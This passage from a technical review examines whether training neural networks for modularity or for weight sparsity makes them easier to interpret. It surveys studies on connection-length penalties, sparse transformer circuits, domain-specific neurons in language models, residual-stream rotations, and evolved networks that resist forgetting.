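A simpler explanation is that the penalty made units more alike. Copying 16 units that carry nearly the same signal should move the output further than copying 16 unrelated ones, because their effects add up. Activity did become less varied, with 142 dimensions describing 95 per cent of its variation under the strongest penalty, compared with 167 without the penalty. Dropout similarly raised Newman modularity in Lange and colleagues' networks by producing near-copies of units.

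The statistical evidence for the increase from 1.68 to 2.79 is also weaker than reported. Ranka and colleagues give a p-value below 0.0001, but they treat 20 classes in each of three networks as 60 independent measurements, even though classes tested in the same network share its weights. Comparing the averages for the three networks gives p = 0.082. In a smaller transformer, trained once at each penalty strength, the ratio was 1.19 without the penalty and 1.12 at full strength.

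Ranka and colleagues also found signs of reduced superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activity, and the number of active features fell by 11 per cent under the strongest penalty. But accuracy explained 72 per cent of the variation in that number across their nine networks, so the drop may partly reflect lower accuracy. They describe an autoencoder that allows 32 active features at a time but report averages above 1,000, and the two figures cannot both be right for the same autoencoder.

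### Penalizing long connections

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) use a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position in space, penalize each weight in proportion to the length of its connection and sometimes swap neurons to shorten the important connections. The penalty favors networks whose strongly connected neurons are close together.

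Liu, Gan and Tegmark report that the resulting modules are visible to the naked eye and that their method gave the highest Newman modularity on every problem they tested. Their evidence for interpretability is mainly how the network diagrams look. Such diagrams are useful for small problems such as mathematical formulas, where a reader can trace the lines, but a diagram of a network with billions of weights would be unreadable in any layout.

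*Growing Brains* applied the method to recurrent networks trained on a set of related tasks. Neurons with similar functions moved close together and connected to one another, forming clusters that were both structural and functional. The method also balanced accuracy against sparsity better than an L1 penalty. Penalizing connection length may therefore encourage specialization in a way that C does not, because it lets training determine which neurons belong together, while C rewards any separation into the assigned blocks.

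Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, went further and tested what the modules do. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents moved through small grids to reach a goal, in some cases while avoiding moving obstacles. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a penalty of

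λ Σ log( (d − 0.95)|w| + 1 )

where w is a weight and d is the length of its connection, between 1 and about 1.41. Before the logarithm, a given weight counts about nine times as much on the longest connection as on the shortest. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. If the length factor were 1, two weights of 1 would cost 1.39 together, but one weight of 2 would cost only 1.10.

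Soligo and colleagues then looked for the modules, starting with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that searches for groups with high Newman modularity. The algorithm tended to cut modules into pieces that did not run through the whole network, so they merged neighbouring groups whenever this raised the sum of isolation and alignment. Isolation is the share of a module's weight that stays inside it. Alignment is the similarity between groups found from the weights and groups found from correlated activity.

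The final modules corresponded to directions of movement. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by replacing its parameters with a large negative number and watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In a task where the agent had to reach one of two keys, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. With a weaker penalty in the same task, disabling one module reduced moves in its direction by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent.

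The agents in the obstacle tasks still chose sensibly among the remaining directions. They succeeded less often, but the share of their actions that led to failure did not rise. When Soligo and colleagues instead reversed the sign of a module's parameters, the agent moved in the wrong direction and performed much worse. This experiment comes closer than any other here to the engineer's idea of a module, a part you can switch off without breaking the rest.

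At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the success rate fell by 11.4 per cent in the two-dimensional obstacle task and 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8 per cent in the task with keys. The networks also had at least about 90 per cent fewer parameters, so sparsity might explain part of the separation.

Soligo and colleagues tested this by training networks with a penalty that did not depend on distance. When the penalty was strong, those networks were almost as well isolated, because separate pathways form anyway when so few connections remain. Distance mattered more for alignment, which rose further when the penalty depended on connection length. The tasks also divide into more obvious parts than most tasks people give to large models, since an agent mainly needs the goal's horizontal position to move left or right.

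### When the score becomes the target

Optimization can raise a modularity score in any way the formula allows, including by rescaling weights without changing a ReLU network's outputs. For example, one ReLU unit might receive a connection of weight 3 from its own group and nothing from the other, while a second unit receives a connection of weight 1 from its own group and one of weight 2 from the other. C is then (9 + 1)/(9 + 1 + 4), or 0.71. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten raises C to 901/905, or 0.996, but the second unit still depends mostly on the other group.

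Scaling every unit's incoming weights to the same total before calculating C would close this loophole but leave others open. In the language models, Golechha and colleagues made only the feedforward layers modular, so the attention layers could still carry signals between the groups. Fine-tuning can then weaken the connections included in C while the groups keep exchanging the same information through others.

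In Soligo and colleagues' networks, a small change in the penalty was enough to make the structural score a poor indicator of functional modularity. In one version, they subtracted 1 from the connection length instead of 0.95, which removed the penalty on connections straight ahead to the next layer. The networks kept many of these connections and scored high on isolation. But their alignment never exceeded 0.3, so the structural modules poorly matched the groups of units that were active together.

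A network can also become more modular by ignoring part of its task. As the penalty grew in the obstacle tasks, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles, until they used only the goal. These networks were simple and their modules were fully independent, so a developer who looked only at the isolation score would prefer them, even though they ignored the obstacles they were supposed to avoid.

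Training a network to use modules avoids the problems specific to weights, but the network can still score well on a measure because it resembles the training objective. Rossigneux and Haroun's routed network did best on mutual information, which resembles its training term, but its advantage over the ordinary network nearly vanished in one layer when they measured the gap after ablation. Experimenters who train for modularity should therefore use at least one measure that the training did not reward. Ablation is a good choice if they also apply it to an ordinary network and repeat it across several training runs.

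### Whether a smaller circuit is easier to understand

The reduction in circuit size passes part of that test, because Golechha and colleagues trained for C and measured something else. But it does not show that a person could understand the circuits. If an ordinary circuit contained a tenth of their CIFAR-10 network, it would have about 26,700 parameters, and a circuit 38 per cent smaller would have about 16,600. No one could read either circuit weight by weight. The reduction would help an automated search more than a person, because the search would have fewer connections to test.

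Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Training raised C to 1 in every part of the model, and the model still solved the task. It represented numbers as combinations of waves, in much the same pattern that other researchers had found in an ordinary model, so it seems to have learned the same algorithm despite its modular structure. Golechha and colleagues argue that an analyst would have a smaller space to search for the circuit. But the analyst would still have to do the difficult part, which is working out how adding waves produces a remainder.

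Ranka and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. After training with their penalty, a small set of units had more influence on the output, yet each unit was as hard to label as before. Concentrating a computation in a few units helps an analyst find them, but each unit can still have several meanings.

Very large reductions may have a different effect. Soligo and colleagues trained agents to play Pong and obtained a perfect average score from a network with only 37 parameters. In these sparse networks, they could see strong connections from the input that gave the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent had learned to rely on the opponent's position and would fail against one that played differently. When they removed that input and retrained the agents, performance fell only slightly. Sparsity therefore helped people find and fix a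 fault, which is what alignment researchers want from interpretability. But the Pong network had only one module, so a modularity score would not have predicted this benefit.

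## Circuits and functional modules in language models

In language models, too, sparsity may do more than modularity to make circuits easier to analyse.

Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, while the feedforward layers contain the neurons. Both read from the stream and add their results back to it, so any component can affect any later one.

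### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. The share they kept fell gradually from 100 per cent to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparse weights.

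Limiting each neuron to a few connections is meant to discourage superposition. Such a neuron can read or write only a few channels, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many of them.

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well, measuring size as the number of nonzero weights between the circuit's nodes. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads or writes a stream channel. They gave each node an on/off switch, and switching a node off fixes its activity at its average over the training data. An on/off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so they used a smooth approximation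 and adjusted all the switches together to reduce both task error and circuit size.

Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance. Freezing only the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance, which showed that the circuits were also necessary.

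Part of this gap may arise because the method removes whole nodes rather than single weights. If ten neurons in a dense model read from ten channels, all 100 weights count as part of the circuit even if only a few matter, whereas in a sparse model most of those weights are already zero. Removing single weights, which Gao and colleagues would prefer, might shrink the dense circuits further.

They also warn that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, so they worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about one researcher-day. The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second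 neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. This explanation predicts that the model will misclassify long nested lists as flat, because the average shrinks as the text grows, and will misclassify a flat list as nested when an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. The model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Correctly predicting new failures is much better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

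Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce interpretable versions of the most capable models.

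To partly get around this, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

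### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people could understand a single weight without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

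To score a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They repeated this with the weight switched on only where the rule did not apply. A good rule recovers at least 75 per cent of the loss in the first case and at most 25 per cent in the second. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always". The strictest test requires a rule to work reliably across ten samples of new text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

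| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense), general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The difference is even larger if zero weights count as explained. About 98 per cent of the sparse model's weights are zero, so its unexplained weights make up about 1.8 per cent of the total, compared with 98.5 per cent in the dense model.

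Even so, nine in ten of the sparse story model's nonzero weights failed the strictest test. The pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models did not change. Most importantly, the rules describe when each weight matters, but not what it computes or how the weights act together.

### Whether sparsity is the better predictor

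Neither study trained for modularity or used a modularity score to predict its results. In the nearest comparison, which used Golechha and colleagues' image classifier, an ordinary network's circuits were about 1.6 times as large as those of a network trained to raise C. The corresponding factor for sparse training was 16, but the networks, tasks and ways of counting differ too much for a comparison of the two factors to mean much.

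A better reason to favour sparsity is that sparse training restricts how many connections a unit has, while raising C restricts where they go. With a high C, each unit in a 64-unit layer split into four equal groups can still receive input from all 16 units in its own group, which leaves plenty of room for superposition.

The sparse circuits are also not modules in the structural sense. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. A normalized cut would penalize the circuit for the other 32, which lead outside it. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues think that an analyst could have traced the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task, but that the bracket circuit would probably be too hard to trace that way. How easily a circuit can be traced seems to depend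 more on the number of connections than on whether they stay inside a group.

The evidence is therefore stronger for sparsity than for modularity, but the two are hard to separate. Removing weights lowered the n-cut of fully connected image classifiers, and strong penalties isolated the pathways in Soligo and colleagues' agents even when the penalty ignored distance. If modular networks were found to have smaller circuits, sparsity alone might explain it.

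### Circuits that recur and circuits that overlap

Most language models are dense, and analysts have to work with the circuits they can find. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that a useful circuit needs two properties that standard tests don't measure. It should be consistent, meaning that the model uses mostly the same parts for different examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

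They tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear for at least half of the examples. "Reuse" is the share of an average example's parts that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they switched circuits off and calculated

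specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task without its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it without another task's circuit

They did this once with whole components (attention heads and feedforward layers) and once with individual neurons. They also estimated contributions with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which appear in that order in the table.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
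| Median reuse | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, points | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits made of components such as attention heads are consistent but hardly specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons are fairly specific but inconsistent, so neither gives an analyst a stable, separate circuit for each task. When the task was to identify which of two named people received something, removing the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy.

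Some of the overlap between component circuits follows from their size. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, has 234 components, of which 26 are feedforward layers. The top 10 per cent is 23 components, and under EAP-IG more than nine tenths of the Gemma circuits consisted of feedforward layers. If each task's circuit contains about 20 of the 26 layers, any two tasks must share at least 14. Removing either circuit then disables most of the model's feedforward layers, so both tasks can be expected to fail. The result is still a reason for caution about circuits of this kind, but it does not establish that the model lacks separate mechanisms for the tasks.

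Circuits varied more with the estimation method than with the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 under EAP-IG. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23. A claim that a model reuses one circuit for several tasks may therefore depend as much on the estimation method as on the model.

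Addition was the one task with a fairly separate set of components. Removing components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to the circuit it was paired with eliminated 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing components exclusive to one circuit damaged other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feedforward layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do general work that every task needs. If so, the overlap may reflect useful sharing rather than a failure to find the right circuits.

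### Neurons that serve one domain

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer divisions. It tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a different network of regions in the human brain.

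Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. In a language task, changing "the key" to "the keys" changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". Han and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap largely recovered the domains without using domain labels.

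Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by replacing their activity with activity from the altered prompt. They selected neurons using one task and measured the fall in accuracy on each of the other tasks.

| Neurons selected with a task in | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
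| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language was by far the most separate domain. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. Physical and social reasoning were less separate, and removing the neurons for either one did about four times as much damage inside that domain as outside it.

The figure for language is less surprising given how the neurons were found. Comparing "the key" with "the keys" picks out neurons that help select the right verb form. It misses neurons that respond equally to both prompts, even if the model needs them to read the reasoning tasks, which are also in English. The "language neurons" are therefore only those that affect certain linguistic choices, and few answers in physics or arithmetic depend on them.

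Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with GPT-2, which can represent word meanings but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Some overlap that vocabulary could not explain also remained after further controls for prompt similarity.

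Three differences between the studies largely explain why Han and colleagues found separation where Li and Subramani found overlap. The most important is which parts of the model they compared. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but that each domain used mostly different neurons. Suppose arithmetic and social reasoning each use 50 neurons in a layer of 10,000, with none in common. The overlap is zero if you count neurons and complete if you count layers, and removing the layer disables both abilities. When Li and Subramani counted neurons, they also found that most tasks used different ones.

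The second difference is in how the studies interpret broad effects. When disrupting neurons selected with one language task also impairs other language tasks, Han and colleagues count this as evidence of a language module, whereas Li and Subramani would count it as a lack of specificity. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits also overlapped for one closely related pair of tasks, the easy and difficult versions of the same set of science questions. Both results fit a model in which related tasks share neurons and unrelated tasks mostly do not.

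The studies also differ in how much of the model they alter. Li and Subramani's main experiment sets the activity of component circuits to zero, and these circuits typically contain at least 9 per cent of a model's components. Han and colleagues alter 0.1 per cent of the neurons and leave intact whatever the two versions of a prompt have in common. The number of units altered probably matters more than what replaces their activity, because Han and colleagues got similar results with zeros and with average activity.

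Unlike the two studies above, *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns every neuron to exactly one module. It divides the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a collection of texts into matched groups. The algorithm looks for groups of similar size whose neurons are strongly active on the texts matched to them. This can be useful for discovering topics that nobody listed in advance. But the method does not allow modules to overlap, so their separateness is not evidence about the models.

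### Modules that no grouping of neurons can reveal

These studies all look for modules among neurons or larger components. A function may instead correspond to a direction in the joint activity of many units, as in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues separated only after rotating their activity space. This is a particular problem for weight-based scores in the residual stream, because a rotation can change the score without changing what the model does.

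In a small example, unit a writes to channel 1, which unit c reads, and unit b writes to channel 2, which unit d reads. All four weights are 1. The groups {a, channel 1, c} and {b, channel 2, d} have no connections between them, so Q is 0.5, its maximum for two groups. Rotating the two channels by 45 degrees and adjusting the weights to match connects every unit to both channels, with a weight of 0.71 or −0.71. What a sends to d through one channel cancels what it sends through the other, so the network still computes the same function. But every connection is now equally strong, and no grouping has a Q above 0.

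A transformer's residual stream permits rotations of this kind, apart from details of how the model normalizes it, because components add to it and read from it linearly. Rotating the activity of neurons in the feedforward layers, however, generally changes the computation, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. Sparse training removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream, since a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero. This may help explain why single channels in Gao and colleagues' models often have a recognizable meaning.

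Saha and colleagues tried to separate syntax (how a sentence is built) from semantics (what it means) in language models. For each sentence, they used paraphrases, as well as sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. They divided a layer's activity into a syntax part, a semantics part and a remainder. If the division works, a sentence's nearest neighbours in the syntax part share its structure, and those in the semantics part share its meaning.

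Their score for each part is its success at finding the intended matches minus the other part's success, divided by its own. It is 0 if the other part does equally well and 1 if the other part finds none. These are the scores for the single nearest neighbour in one model:

| How the activity was divided | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| After a rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
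| After any invertible linear change | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Their table's caption attributes the figures to Pythia-410M, while the text attributes them to GPT-2 XL, but other models showed the same pattern. Vision models also showed it when Saha and colleagues separated what an image depicts from its artistic style, although the method worked poorly for style in ResNets.

This evidence is weaker than their evidence from recurrent networks because they did not remove either part from the language models. It shows that syntax and semantics are readable from different directions, but not that the model uses them separately. The result is still compatible with Han and colleagues' report of separate language neurons, because broad domains could occupy mostly different neurons while functions within one domain, such as syntax and semantics, share them.

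Changing the basis (the set of axes used to describe activity) does not always solve the problem. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using the directions that sparse autoencoders find instead of neurons. Circuits made of these directions were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

A direction can also be essential to one ability while supporting others. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Deleting two specific directions from the residual stream eliminated 82 to 96 per cent of this ability in six models, while deleting two random directions had almost no effect. But deleting the specific directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7. For comparison, a model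 that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. In the larger models, the deletion ruined much more than induction, so the two directions are not an induction module.

### Newman modularity beside a known circuit

Wang also calculated Q for a graph of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already identified the heads responsible for induction in this model, so the communities found from the weights can be compared directly with a known circuit.

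The strength of an edge depends on whether one head writes to the directions that a later head reads:

coupling = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The first head writes with the matrix W, and the second reads with the matrix R. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each matrix involves only one direction, the coupling is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the coupling. In the two-channel example, it is 1 between a and c and 0 between a and d, both before and after the rotation. Wang's graph therefore avoids the problem with a graph of individual weights.

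Wang kept only couplings that were exceptionally strong for the distance between the two heads. This left a network of 133 heads and 717 links, weighted from 1 to 3. The Louvain algorithm divided the network into five communities, with a modularity (Q) of 0.283. All five induction heads were in one community of 30, and they stayed together in each of ten runs with different random seeds. Random assignment to communities of these sizes would put all five together only about once in 440 tries. However, this figure overstates how surprising the grouping is, because all five heads read strongly from the same earlier head, which makes them likely to end up in the same community.

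The value of Q itself is unimpressive. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's work on random graphs gives an approximate maximum of

Q = (1 − 2/√n) (2/k)^(2/3)

for a graph with n nodes and an average of k links per node. With 133 nodes and 10.8 links per node, this is about 0.27. The formula ignores the link weights and the unequal number of links per head, so the comparison is rough, but 0.283 is no evidence by itself that GPT-2's heads form communities. The division into communities was informative even though the score was not.

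Wang then tested whether the community was responsible for induction by freezing each head's output at its average value. The table gives the percentage of induction ability lost. In GPT-2 large, the community contained only four of the five induction heads.

| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads frozen | Rest of the community frozen | Whole community frozen | Random heads frozen |
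|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 23.9 |

The random sets contain as many heads as the community but none of its members. A loss above 100 per cent means the model predicted the repeated passage worse than the original.

In GPT-2 medium, other heads can take over from the five known heads, so an analyst who froze only those five would conclude that they hardly matter. Because the community includes many of these substitutes, searching for communities helped find parts of the mechanism that tests on the best-known heads would miss.

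But the community is much larger than the circuit an analyst would want. It contains about a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 small and a quarter of those in GPT-2 large. In GPT-2 large, freezing random heads also did considerable damage. Wang chose this community because its function was known in advance, and did not investigate what the other four do. The graph shows which heads could communicate, but not which ones do so on a particular text. Wang relates Q to a circuit in only one model, so the result doesn't show whether induction would be easier to trace in a model with a higher Q.

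## Sequential-learning experiments on forgetting

Most of the networks described so far learned all their tasks together. A network that learns tasks one after another often forgets the earlier ones, and many researchers expect separate modules to prevent this.

### Protection and its price

Forgetting happens because training on a new task changes weights that an old task still depends on. Suppose two tasks share one hidden unit. Each task has its own input, and the output is that input's weight multiplied by a shared output weight. After training on task A, its input weight and the output weight are both 1, so the output is 1, which is correct. Task B's input weight is also 1, but its correct output is 4. Gradient descent raises that input weight and the shared output weight equally until both are 2. Task A's output is now 1 × 2 = 2 instead of 1, although its input weight never changed.

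The network could have handled both tasks, for example with an input weight of 0.5 for task A. But training on task B alone never adjusts that weight. If each task had its own hidden unit and output weight, task A's output would have stayed at 1.

Sharing can also help, a benefit called transfer. If task B needed an output of 1, the shared network would give the right answer before any training on B, whereas a separate unit with an output weight near zero would have to learn it from scratch. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* that complete separation may eliminate transfer along with interference. Separation is therefore most useful when the tasks have little in common.

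Having few connections between modules does not protect an old task unless activity or learning also stays within one module, which a structural score does not measure. If both modules are active during training on task B, that training changes the weights in both.

### Modules from simulated evolution

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated evolution. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks, scores each one on a task and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the better ones. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, used this method with a goal that kept changing but always consisted of the same subproblems. Their networks became modular and adapted quickly to new goals, while networks with a fixed goal did neither. Later researchers found that the effect appears only at certain rates of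 change and does not always appear in other types of network.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules without changing the goal, by selecting networks for a low sum of squared connection lengths as well as good performance. The sum counted in a quarter of the selection decisions. The main task was to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right side of an eight-pixel artificial retina. The network had three hidden layers with at most 8, 4 and 2 units, and evolution ran for 25,000 generations.

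The median Newman modularity, Q, was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The most modular division of the network put the left and right inputs in different groups in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The modular networks also performed slightly better, with a median of 100 per cent correct answers compared with 98 per cent.

Clune and colleagues then took networks that had mastered the task and changed the goal to reporting an object on either side. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, and the others needed 65. When the goals were switched in the reverse order, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations, respectively.

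This experiment is relevant to forgetting at most by analogy, because the networks adapted through mutation and selection and were not retested on the first goal. The connection cost also still applied during adaptation, and networks with lower connection costs had fewer connections to adjust. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016), a later study of connection costs, acknowledges that sparsity might explain some or all of the faster adaptation of modular networks.

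### Remembering two seasons

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tested forgetting directly. Each network controlled a simulated animal that had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. Summer and winter each had four foods, two of them poisonous. A season lasted five days, the animal met every food once a day, and the seasons alternated for three years. The poisonous foods stayed the same throughout an animal's life but were chosen at random for each new life, so the networks could not evolve to have the answers built in.

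The networks had 10 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 4 and 2 units, and one output that determined whether the animal ate. Eight inputs identified the foods and two signalled reward or punishment. During the animal's life, weights changed according to the rule

Δw = 0.04 × m × (activity of sending unit) × (activity of receiving unit)

Here m is a signal from units that control learning in the units they connect to. When m is zero, the weight does not change. A network can therefore evolve to switch off learning in the part that stores the summer foods while the animal learns about the winter ones.

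Ellefsen and colleagues ran evolution 100 times with a connection cost, here the number of connections, and 100 times without it. An animal's performance is 1 if it eats all the nutritious food and no poison, and 0.5 if it eats everything or nothing. They also ran one variation in which they reset the learned weights at the end of each season, and another in which they removed the units that control learning. The table gives medians. Ellefsen and colleagues do not report Q for the experiment with resets.

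| Experiment | Q, with cost | Q, no cost | Performance, with cost | Performance, no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Weights reset each season | – | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No control of learning | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The connection cost improved performance in the main experiment but not when the networks had to start each season afresh. Ellefsen and colleagues conclude that the cost helps by reducing forgetting. However, networks that lost everything at the end of each season still reached 0.91, so forgetting alone cannot explain a score of 0.78. Something must also have made the new season harder to learn. Many networks without a connection cost never learned the foods of one or both seasons.

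Retention was difficult to measure for the same reason, since a network has to learn something before it can forget it. Ellefsen and colleagues therefore compared only the 50 best runs from each condition. They let the networks learn the winter foods for 50 days, then exposed them to summer for 20 days. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost retained more of their winter performance and also learned the summer foods better. In a separate test over many simulated lives, these networks forgot a smaller percentage of what they had learned, partly because they had learned more, but the number of times they forgot a season's foods did not differ significantly.

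The networks in the last row of the table had the highest Q and the lowest performance, which does not fit the idea that Q predicts memory. They also had a less capable learning rule, so this is not a fair test of Q, but it shows that a more modular structure helps little when the network cannot control where it learns.

### Modularity or sparsity

The connection cost changed sparsity far more than modularity. Networks evolved with the cost had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 for the others, while modularity (Q) differed by only 0.05. Across both conditions, performance correlated with modularity and sparsity, which also correlated with each other. Ellefsen and colleagues believe that sparsity produces modularity, which then reduces forgetting, but they acknowledge that sparsity itself might be responsible.

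They report p-values for these correlations, which we can use to estimate their strength. If all three tests cover the 200 networks in their plot, performance correlates with sparsity at about 0.54 and with modularity at about 0.30, and sparsity correlates with modularity at about 0.77. Adjusting for sparsity then changes the correlation between modularity and performance from 0.30 to about −0.2. This calculation assumes linear relationships and concerns overall performance, not retention. Still, these data give no sign that more modular networks perform better than equally sparse but less modular ones.

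Ellefsen and colleagues also found that networks with a separate module for the reward and punishment inputs performed better than those without one (median 0.87 versus 0.80). But this module appeared in 31 per cent of runs with a connection cost and only 4 per cent of runs without one. Nearly nine in ten networks with the module had therefore evolved with the cost, so comparing networks with and without the module is largely the same as comparing those evolved with and without the cost.

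The module separates learning signals from food inputs, not summer knowledge from winter knowledge. The original argument was that each season's knowledge would be protected in its own module, but two years later one of the same researchers pointed out that such modules had never appeared.

### The modularity of the working part

Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, tried to produce those missing modules. They gave each unit a position in space and placed two sources of a simulated chemical on opposite sides of the network, with the left active only in summer and the right only in winter. Each source allowed learning only in units within a fixed distance of it, so the two seasons changed different parts of the network.

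Velez and Clune used a simpler version of the food task. The same foods appeared in both seasons, each described by three binary digits. One digit, which could differ between seasons, determined whether a food was nutritious. The networks had layers of 5, 12, 8, 6 and 2 units, with a separate output for each season. Velez and Clune ran evolution 50 times in each of four conditions, with or without the chemical and with or without a connection cost.

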